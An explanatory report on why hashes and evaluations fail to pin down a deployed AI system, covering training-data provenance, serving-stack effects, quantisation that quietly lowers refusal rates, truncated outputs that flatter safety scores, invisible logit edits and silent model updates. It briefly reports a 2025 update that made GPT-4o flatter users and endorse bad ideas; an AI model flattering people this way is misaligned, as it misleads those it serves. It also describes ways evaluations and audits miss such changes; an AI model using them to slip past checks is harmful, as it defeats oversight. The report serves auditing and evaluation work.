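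Most large datasets begin with web content, which changes over time. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how a data vendor may change its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, without giving the people who train on the data a new version number. Two developers can therefore both truthfully write "web crawl, filtered" and have different data. Developers can avoid this by saving a snapshot when they collect the data and referring to that snapshot. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS do this for datasets, much as version control does for code. For data that change constantly, Friedman and Leiserson would accept a dated release identifier. This is practical, but the identifier establishes what the data contained only if someone kept a copy of that release.

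Datasets distributed as links are even harder to identify by hash. LAION-5B, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, is a list of about five billion web addresses with captions, and anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures. The hash of the list stays the same when a picture disappears, or when a new owner of a lapsed domain puts a different picture at the old address. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a demonstration that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical for about 60 dollars. If the list included a hash of each picture, downloaders could reject the substitutes, but they would also reject pictures that a website had only resized, and they still couldn't recover the missing ones. To identify the training data, a developer has to hash the pictures it actually downloaded.

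Owners of private or licensed data often cannot publish it and may not want to admit to having it. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat training data and its lineage as trade secrets. They would still keep the training data fields and have the developer record missing information as a known unknown. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes listing references and cryptographic bindings in place of the raw data. If the list used ordinary hashes, anyone with a copy of a licensed dataset could hash it and check whether it was on the list. A cryptographic commitment prevents this because its hash also covers a secret random number, which the developer can reveal to an auditor along with the data.

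### Why a dataset hash doesn't prove training

This information identifies a dataset but doesn't show that the developer trained the model on it. A developer could publish the hash of a clean, properly licensed dataset, train on different data, and sign both the hash and the weights, and no one could detect the mismatch.

Reproducible builds provide a way to check ordinary software. In such a build, the same source code in the same build environment always gives the same program, bit for bit, so a sceptic can compile the code and compare hashes. A mismatch is evidence of tampering.

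Retraining a model doesn't usually reproduce the same weights, because the result depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 rounds back to 16,777,216, however many times it is repeated. Adding two 1s together first and then adding the result gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which these finish varies from run to run. Each tiny difference affects the next adjustment of the weights, and a large run makes millions of adjustments. Two honest runs on the same machines end with different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a developer misreported how a model was trained. Forcing a fixed order on identical machines is possible but slows training, and anyone checking the weights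 would still have to pay for the whole run again.

Researchers working on proofs of training data look for something weaker than an identical result. In one of the three approaches that Cesarano and Monperrus outline, a developer isolates the steps that repeat exactly, such as cleaning the data and saving the files, and lets outsiders check them by hash, so outsiders have to take less on trust. Cesarano and Monperrus also list quantisation as repeatable, though GGUF experiments by Liu and Tsai suggest that this holds only when the recipe and environment are fully recorded.

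Another approach accepts a rerun whose result is close enough to the original. For example, a developer could save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run and publish commitments to all the checkpoints and to the order of the data. An auditor would then pick 5 of the 100 segments at random, repeat them from the saved starting points, and check that each ends near the developer's next checkpoint. The audit takes about a twentieth of the computation used in the original training. If the developer used undeclared data in 20 segments, the auditor has a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one segment is bad, the chance is 5 per cent. Because the check has to allow for rounding differences, it may miss a change to the data that is subtle enough to move the weights less than rounding does. The auditor also has to see the data, so the public could never carry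 out this check.

The remaining approach is to have trusted hardware or an independent operator monitor the training. Hardware can sign a record of the code and data it loaded. AICert, for example, ties dataset hashes and training settings to the finished weights, but supports only fine-tuning inside one prepared software container. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) takes the independent-operator approach, with a platform that trains the model for the developer. The developer uploads data and settings but cannot run any code, and the platform hashes all inputs and outputs and signs the resulting inventory. In the paper's tests, the platform detected every kind of unauthorised change tried and added almost no running time.

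The prototype restricts developers to classification and regression models in TensorFlow, trained with procedures approved in advance. Laboratories develop frontier models very differently. Developers can also start from an existing model that they upload, but the platform has no information about the data used to train it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, neither statistical reruns nor hardware attestation yet exists at the scale of frontier training.

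### Are inventories worth the trouble?

The best argument for bills of materials is that models trained on harmful data are hard to trace without them. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list those models because no software connected them to the dataset. Even unverified bills of materials would have helped, because most developers had no reason to lie about using a popular public dataset.

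Buyers can also use inventories as leverage. Friedman and Leiserson point out that it is easy to tell whether an inventory exists and is well formed, and that a seller may be in breach of contract if the product deviates from its inventory. They compare this with the payment card industry, whose security standard already requires an inventory of custom and third-party software. Friedman led much of the US government's SBOM work, so this is an advocate's case, but it doesn't depend on anyone checking every entry in advance, because the buyer can sue if an entry turns out to be false. The law firm Morgan Lewis also expects the G7 elements to help companies with some of their duties under the EU's AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

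Critics reply that this produces paperwork. Nathanson and colleagues reached that view by filling in the forms. Vandendriessche and colleagues make a similar complaint about an industry proposal that has no hashes or signatures and so depends entirely on the developer's honesty. Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the "not mandatory" elements in the G7 text can serve as a minimum, and they find some, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They also concede that an inventory cannot capture the state of a system at a particular moment, which is what a user of the homework helper would need to know.

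Evidence on uptake is thin and comes mostly from people who favor wider adoption. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with ordinary software bills of materials. Friedman and Leiserson call practical implementation for AI nascent. They know of several companies that sell AI inventory tools, at least two open-source projects, and more than one large contractor that claims to keep such inventories internally.

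The lockfile, an idea Cesarano and Monperrus borrow from programming, is a more promising way to match an evaluation to a running system. An ordinary lockfile fixes the exact version of every package, and the installation tool can refuse anything else. An AI lockfile would do the same for the whole tested system, including the checkpoint, adapter, prompt template and filter settings, so that changing any of them would raise an error. A company that holds the weights could build something close to this now. An API customer has no copy of the model, so the provider would have to agree to keep serving the pinned snapshot.

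## How the serving stack changes behaviour when the weights do not

Suppose the homework helper's provider loads the weights that the developer signed in March, and an inspector who hashes the files in June finds that the hashes match. The reply a pupil gets still depends on the template, system prompt, router, inference engine, number format, sampler and output filter. Someone can change any of these without changing the weights file.

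### Before the request reaches the model

A single wrong marker in the prompt template can substantially lower a model's benchmark score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* describes such a fault in Ollama, a program for running models on local machines. Ollama put a start-of-text marker in front of every prompt, even when the researchers sent a finished prompt and switched off Ollama's formatting. Removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 8.3 points.

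One line in a system prompt can also change a model's evaluation results. In April 2026 Anthropic told the models in its programming tool, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final reply. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

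Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse that spring. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before answering, and reversed this a month later. In some sessions, a bug also deleted earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. None of the three changes affected the API. An evaluator who tested the same models through the API in those weeks would have measured a better system than the one Claude Code users had.

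Some services, such as OpenRouter, route requests to other companies. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, notes that several companies behind OpenRouter serve open-weight models at reduced precision (8, 6 or 4 bits). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b by running a mathematics competition 32 times on each. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) found some of the differences surprising.

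### The engine

*The Silent Hyperparameter* contains the most careful comparison of engines. The researchers ran five open-weight models on five engines and a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts, chip and 16-bit precision fixed, and the sampler always took the most probable token.

The effect depended heavily on the model. On GSM8K, the best and worst results for each of the three Qwen3 models were less than 0.4 of a point apart. The gap was 10.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model that scored 78.5 per cent on the reference implementation and 61.9 on Ollama. Changing the chip mattered much less. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K runs for the Llama and DeepSeek models on a different NVIDIA processor, scores changed by about a point or less.

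Default settings caused much of the largest gaps. By default, Ollama applies a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This hurts performance in arithmetic, where the same numbers recur, and turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. A user who knows about such defaults can correct them.

The remaining differences are numerical and harder to remove. Prefix caching, for example, stores an engine's work on the opening of a prompt and reuses it for later requests, which changes the order of some additions. Turning caching off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points, or seven questions. No numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. Verma found that, even within one engine, changing only the attention backend (the code that relates each token to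 the earlier ones) altered the text of 39 to 55 per cent of replies.

The researchers also ran JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing whether attackers can trick a model into harmful replies. The attackers' success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks well on all of them. A shift of that size would lower the homework helper's refusal rate from 97 per cent to about 88, below a buyer's threshold of 95.

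### How quantisation rounds the weights

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to about 35 gigabytes, plus a little extra for the scaling factors, so it fits on fewer chips.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and stores one scaling factor for each group of weights. For example, suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 2.80. The largest must become 7, so the scale is 2.80 / 7 = 0.40. Dividing each weight by 0.40 gives 0.3, −1.25, 0.775 and 7, which round to 0, −1, 1 and 7. To use the weights, the engine multiplies these whole numbers by 0.40.

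| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | −0.50 | 0.31 | 2.80 |
| Stored, one group of four | 0 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| Restored | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 2.80 |
| Stored, two groups of two | 2 | −7 | 1 | 7 |
| Restored | 0.14 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.80 |

With a single group, the large fourth weight makes the scale coarse for all the weights, and the first weight rounds to zero. Splitting the weights into two groups gives the first pair a finer scale but requires storing a second scaling factor. Both versions are "INT4", but they hold different numbers and would have different hashes.

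Quantization methods differ in more than group size. GPTQ rounds weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then rescales them to reduce their rounding error. Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF recipe, keeps some tensors at higher precision than others. People call all three "4-bit", so identifying the quantized weights requires a hash of those weights or a complete record of the conversion.

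A provider can also quantise without creating a new file. Some engines load 16-bit weights and round them in memory at start-up. An engine can store its cache, the intermediate results it keeps for earlier tokens, at 8 bits. Neither changes the hash of the weights file on disk.

Rounding affects a reply by changing the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose that after a harmful request, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") scores 5.02 and "Sure" scores 5.00. An error of 0.03 can put "Sure" first, and the rest of the reply builds on that word. If "I" led by three points, the same error would not change which token ranked first.

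### How much quantisation changes refusals

Teams that quantise a model often check that its answers are still good and assume it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using six models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, including the baselines. Kadadekar measured quality by coherence and similarity to reference answers, and safety by refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

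The study calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth nearly did. Their refusal rates fell by about 11 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose score on one quality measure, BERTScore, rose by 8.5 points.

| Format | Copies tested | Hidden or near-hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, by a judge model's labels (points) |
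|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The range is wide. Across 22 copies in the four mildest GGUF formats, refusal rates based on the judge's labels never changed by more than 3 points. One of these formats, Q4_K_M, has the same nominal bit count as AWQ and GPTQ, so bit count alone is a poor guide to safety. Even so, one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed Kadadekar's full set of checks.

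These figures depend on the scorer. The counts of dangerous copies and the 68-point loss come from the study's direct refusal measure, whereas the largest change was 57 points when scored by the judge model. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from a keyword rule and from the judge differed by 65 points. The main finding looks more robust than this gap suggests, because all ten dangerous copies kept their classification after a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items.

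Losses under AWQ and GPTQ were mostly smaller in larger models: 62 to 68 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 21 to 23 for Llama 3.2 3B and 12 to 16 for Mistral 7B. If the trend continues, much larger models may lose little, but Kadadekar didn't test any. Kadadekar also tested only one copy of each model in each format, so a bad result may come from that particular conversion and not from the method in general.

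Kadadekar could not tell which copies were dangerous by looking inside the models. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that governs refusal, but that direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy Kadadekar examined. The wording of refusals was a better clue, because dangerous copies tended to lose their stock opening phrases. An index based on this loss flagged all ten dangerous copies and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised copies as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the index on those same copies, and recommends it only for deciding which copies must not skip a direct safety test.

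### Why the same request gets different replies

The same prompt can get different replies at temperature 0, even though the sampler always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City".

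The underlying reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, which also makes training hard to repeat. A computer that rounds to three significant digits after every step gets 1,230 if it adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right, but 1,240 if it adds the two 4s first. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

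The order depends on how many users' requests the server processes together, as a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can do all the adding for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the engine splits the long sums between cores. One core might take the 1,230 while another adds the two 4s, giving 1,240 where a busy server would have got 1,230. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

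A server that receives exactly the same batch twice produces exactly the same numbers, but users can't see or control the other requests in the batch, so the same prompt can give different results. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary in text generation because cores finish in an unpredictable order, though this can happen in training.

Mixture-of-experts models can add more variation. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that limits on how much each expert can handle may make a token's route depend on the other requests in the batch. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding difference could also change which one is chosen, and the token would then pass through different weights.

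Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and these kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They made all 1,000 replies about Feynman identical. Qwen3-235B, the model tested, is a mixture-of-experts model, so the identical replies also show that routing added no variation of its own in that set-up. Replies are guaranteed to match only while the hardware and software stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues expect comparisons between providers to still have to allow for some numerical noise, because providers use different chips and engines.

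The kernels are also slower. In a 2025 test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the standard engine produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut this to 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard engine took. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the SGLang engine that builds on this work.

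In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those whose outputs nobody needs to reproduce exactly, and propose an alternative they call verified speculation. A provider could use deterministic mode only for audits, but the audits would then test a stack that ordinary users don't get.

Numerical noise pushes some replies toward refusal and others away from it, so it matters little for a refusal rate unless the rate is close to a threshold. It matters much more when checking a provider by sending the same prompt and comparing the replies word for word.

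### The sampler and the output filter

The limit on reply length, one of the sampling settings, can determine a score by itself. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it got 0.08 per cent of the problems right with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024. Every reply hit the eight-token limit, nearly always before reaching an answer.

In a safety evaluation, a low output limit could make a model look safer than it is. An eight-token limit leaves room for "I can't help with that" but would cut off a working recipe for a poison, so a scorer that looks for harmful content would find very little. Reasoning models can have the same problem at higher limits, because they may use all their tokens before they begin to answer. Verma saw this with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, which used all 256 tokens on reasoning.

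The output filter comes last. If filters accounted for 200 of the 970 refusals in March and the June service runs without filters, the refusal rate could be anywhere from 77 to 97 per cent, depending on how many of those 200 requests the model would have refused by itself. The evaluator can narrow this down by running the test with and without the filters.

### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some replies worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces all three bugs to Anthropic's serving infrastructure.

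The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

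On 25 August, a faulty configuration on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was the hardest to find. To save time, the TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. New sampling code exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. The fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. An older workaround had hidden the fault until Anthropic, believing it had fixed the cause, removed the workaround.

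Anthropic routinely runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries changes on a small group first, but it still took weeks to find these bugs. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the bugs barely changed its test scores. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

An outside evaluator would probably have missed the first bug too. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, about eight of 1,000 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the model had wrongly complied with all eight, the refusal rate would have fallen only from 97 to 96.2 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. One user could therefore have had a whole conversation on a misconfigured server while an evaluator's run went entirely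 to correctly configured ones.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. That would address the mismatch directly, because the evaluations would run on the same stack that users rely on.

### Kimi K2 at different vendors

Anyone may host an open-weight model, so many companies can run the same weights on different stacks. After releasing its model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that results varied between vendors. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the test the company published for customers to run themselves. The test covers tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to use a function such as a web search. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own version of the test, replays a fixed set of prompts and checks whether the vendor's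 copy calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own API. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity.

These vendors may have scored low without swapping or compressing the model. vLLM is a widely used open-source engine, and its blog post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how this can happen. In the test, Moonshot's API produced 1,286 successful tool calls, while vLLM running the published weights produced 218.

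Most of the failures came from the template. For security reasons, vLLM discarded a setting that the template needed, so prompts ended without the marker that opens the model's turn. The model then continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. vLLM rejected some valid tool calls because their labels were in an unexpected format.

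After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000. The fix changed files in the model's folder but not the weights. A user who had pinned the earlier folder by its root hash would have kept the faulty template, and every hash would still have matched. Cesarano and Monperrus call such hidden dependencies "undeclared behavioral couplings" and note that no installation tool tracks them.

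Much of the remaining gap came from steps Moonshot performs on its own servers. Its API rewrites the labels of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, and a component called the Enforcer prevents the model from calling tools not included in the request. On vLLM, which had no such component, 318 of 1,325 attempted calls failed the format check, some because the model called tools that weren't included. Moonshot's published results therefore measure the weights together with these extra steps, which people don't get when they download the weights.

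Moonshot returned to the problem in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* it attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings, and says its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in reasoning mode. (A top-p of 0.95 limits the sampler to the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability.) Further tests showed widespread gaps between Moonshot's API and those of other vendors. Moonshot sells access to its API, so it benefits when rivals score badly, but the vLLM post confirms that such gaps are real.

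Moonshot's new set of checks takes about 15 hours on 16 graphics processors. It covers sampling settings, reading text in images, visual reasoning, mathematics with long answers, tool calls and programming, but not refusals. Given Kadadekar's results, a vendor could pass every check with a quantised copy of the model that refuses far fewer harmful requests.

### What to record beside the weights hash

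The cases above suggest a minimum record. The table shows an example for the homework helper, using invented values and assuming the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Setting | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Template and tokenizer | Hash of each, and the token numbers of one finished prompt | d21f and a860; a 212-token sample |
| Instructions and history | Hash of the system prompt; rules for dropping old messages or reasoning | 77c0; keeps the last 20 messages |
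| Routing | Who answered each request, with which model; retries and fallbacks | Own servers, no fallback |
| Engine | Name, version, caching, attention backend, any deterministic mode | vLLM 0.11.0, prefix caching off |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, driver version | Two H100s, driver 580 |
| Number format | Precision of weights, calculations and cache; any quantisation recipe and calibration hash | 16-bit throughout |
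| Sampler | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, seed, reasoning effort, length limit | 0.7, 0.95, off, off, 42, high, 4,096 |
| Filters and tool rules | Version and threshold of each filter; limits on tool calls | Input filter 3.2 at 0.8; no tools |
| Test | Date, hashes of questions and scoring code, share of replies cut off by the limit | 12 March; 62bd and 90aa; 0.2% |

The first row includes token IDs because the vLLM post describes them as the only sure way to know what the model received. Recording them would have revealed both Ollama's extra marker and the broken Kimi prompts. The scoring code belongs in the record because Verma scored the same stored replies with three answer-extraction rules and got accuracies from 55 to 90 per cent.

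*The Silent Hyperparameter* examined 2,257 conference papers whose authors had run open-weight models locally and released no code. Only 36 per cent of the papers named the serving engine.

A customer who rents a model through an API can fill in only part of the table. *The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends that such customers record the provider, exact model identifier, date, all API settings and any "system fingerprint", a code that the provider changes when it changes the stack. It also recommends repeating important evaluations and treating the results as tied to their date. A fingerprint would show the customer that something had changed, if the provider updated it honestly, but the customer would still have to ask what had changed or run the 1,000 questions again.

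## Silent updates and the rules on re-evaluation

The homework helper company's program requests a model from the API by name, such as "tutor-large", rather than specifying particular weights. The provider decides which weights, prompts and filters that name currently refers to. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it affects behaviour and the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and a date.

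### How a name leads to a snapshot

When a request arrives, the provider's software looks up the name in a table and finds a snapshot. It then picks machines that hold the snapshot, adds any hidden instructions, runs the filters and writes a model name into the reply. The configuration that answers at time t is therefore

c(t) = (a(name, t), s(t))

where a is the lookup table and s is the rest of the serving stack. A name is pinned if a(name, t) stays the same for as long as the provider offers it. If the provider may point the name at another snapshot, it is an alias. Pinning a name does nothing to stop s(t) from changing.

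Some aliases move to a newer model as soon as it is released. According to Google Cloud's *model versioning*, the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and pointed gemini-flash-latest to it, as a copy of its change log at Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows. Anthropic's *Models overview* (2025) describes a slightly longer delay, with aliases typically moving within a week of a release.

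It can be difficult to find out afterwards when an alias moved to a different snapshot. A developer asked about this on OpenAI's forum, in *Where can I check the model alias updates?* Another user replied from memory that the gpt-4o alias had moved off its May 2024 snapshot about a month after a newer one came out, and that OpenAI had re-pointed some audio models without notice.

### Eleven models called deepseek-chat

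DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists eleven models that the Chinese company offered under the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and July 2026. The company had scheduled the name to be retired that July.

| From | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days in use | Improvement given in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 | Instruction following, 63.9 to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 | Mathematics, 55.0 to 71.0% |
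| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 | Win rate on hard chat prompts, 68.3 to 76.3% |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 | Mathematics (another test), 74.8 to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 | – |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 | Competition mathematics, 39.6 to 59.4% |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, non-thinking mode | 32 | Better use of tools |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, non-thinking mode | 7 | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
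| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, non-thinking mode | 63 | – |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2, non-thinking mode | 144 | – |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, non-thinking mode | 91 | – |

An evaluator who tested deepseek-chat throughout September 2025 would have tested three models and might have published one score for them. DeepSeek announced every change with a version and a date, so none of these updates was silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But a customer's program would have kept working without any sign that the model had changed. The log contains no refusal rate for any of the eleven, so a customer who read it would still not know whether the March result held.

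Putting a version number in the name didn't solve this. DeepSeek replaced deepseek-chat with deepseek-v4-flash, then on 31 July 2026 moved that name from a preview to a retrained model. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. Customers now call deepseek-flash, which has no version number, and DeepSeek upgraded the model behind it on 17 October.

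As of September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the dated version behind each model name. Customers can see which version they are getting, but the page lists no name for requesting an earlier one. DeepSeek has released the weights of most of these models, so a company with enough hardware could run an old snapshot itself.

### Changes under a pinned name

Anthropic makes a stronger promise in *Model IDs and versioning*. The company says that each model ID, including newer ones without a date such as claude-opus-4-6, refers to one fixed snapshot, and that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behaviour under a stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

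It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor. But leaving out safety classifiers makes a large difference to a refusal rate. Filters accounted for 200 of the homework helper's 970 refusals.

An evaluation result can go out of date within days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that three days later the company fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding images. It did not change the models' names. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, which is good practice and which most change logs don't do.

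The same model name can also mean different things at different companies. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days.

A customer who notices a change usually can't tell from outside which part of the system caused it. Camargo (2026) proves a simple version of this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Let P(w) be the probability the model gives to the next token w, and let Q(w) be any other distribution that gives probability only to tokens with P(w) > 0. A provider can turn P into Q without changing the weights by adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to each token's score before sampling.

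Suppose the model begins its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help") 95 per cent of the time and with "Sure" 5 per cent of the time. Adding −0.17 to the score of "I" and 1.39 to that of "Sure" changes these figures to 80 and 20 per cent. Retraining the weights could produce the same change. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell which happened, however many they collect. Camargo concludes that auditors also need something like privileged access, a reference copy to run or attested hardware.

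### The argument over GPT-4

Complaints about changing models became a research subject in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, the share of prime numbers that GPT-4 correctly identified as prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Journalists took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

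The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100 per cent by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking anything. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost everything prime and the June version almost nothing. The model's behaviour had changed a great deal, but it had not lost the ability to identify primes, because it never had that ability.

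A coding test had a similar flaw. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, and the researchers counted those programs as failures because they didn't run as delivered.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and the fall was then from 84 to 51 per cent. Cesarano and Monperrus repeat those figures and add that users had no version selector that would let them roll back. That was true of ChatGPT users, but OpenAI offered API customers both versions as dated snapshots, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613. It extended the life of the March snapshot after developers complained.

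The objection matters less for refusals, because a refusal rate is a measure of behaviour. The same study found that GPT-4 answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June, so anyone relying on the March figure would have been wrong about the June model. The objection matters more for tests of dangerous capabilities. If an updated model scores lower on a test of hacking skill, the update may have changed only its behaviour, and an attacker might recover the old performance with a different prompt.

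Later in 2023 OpenAI added the system fingerprint to its API, and researchers began to develop statistical tests for changes. ChatGPT users still had little warning of changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company later explained that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

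### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study is the most systematic check of what providers disclose. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve other companies' models.

The scorecard rates the nine providers on 29 questions about versions, change logs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations and related matters. Most answers earn 0 or 1 point, some numerical ones earn up to 3, and the maximum total is 37. One person scored every answer using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, date and passage for each score. Where current pages weren't enough, the rater checked archived copies from up to a year earlier.

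A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar cases had received similar scores. The co-author did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed. A difference of a point or two between providers ranked next to each other therefore means little. Scores of zero are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall looked for a counterexample to every question on which all the providers had failed.

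| What the provider does | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
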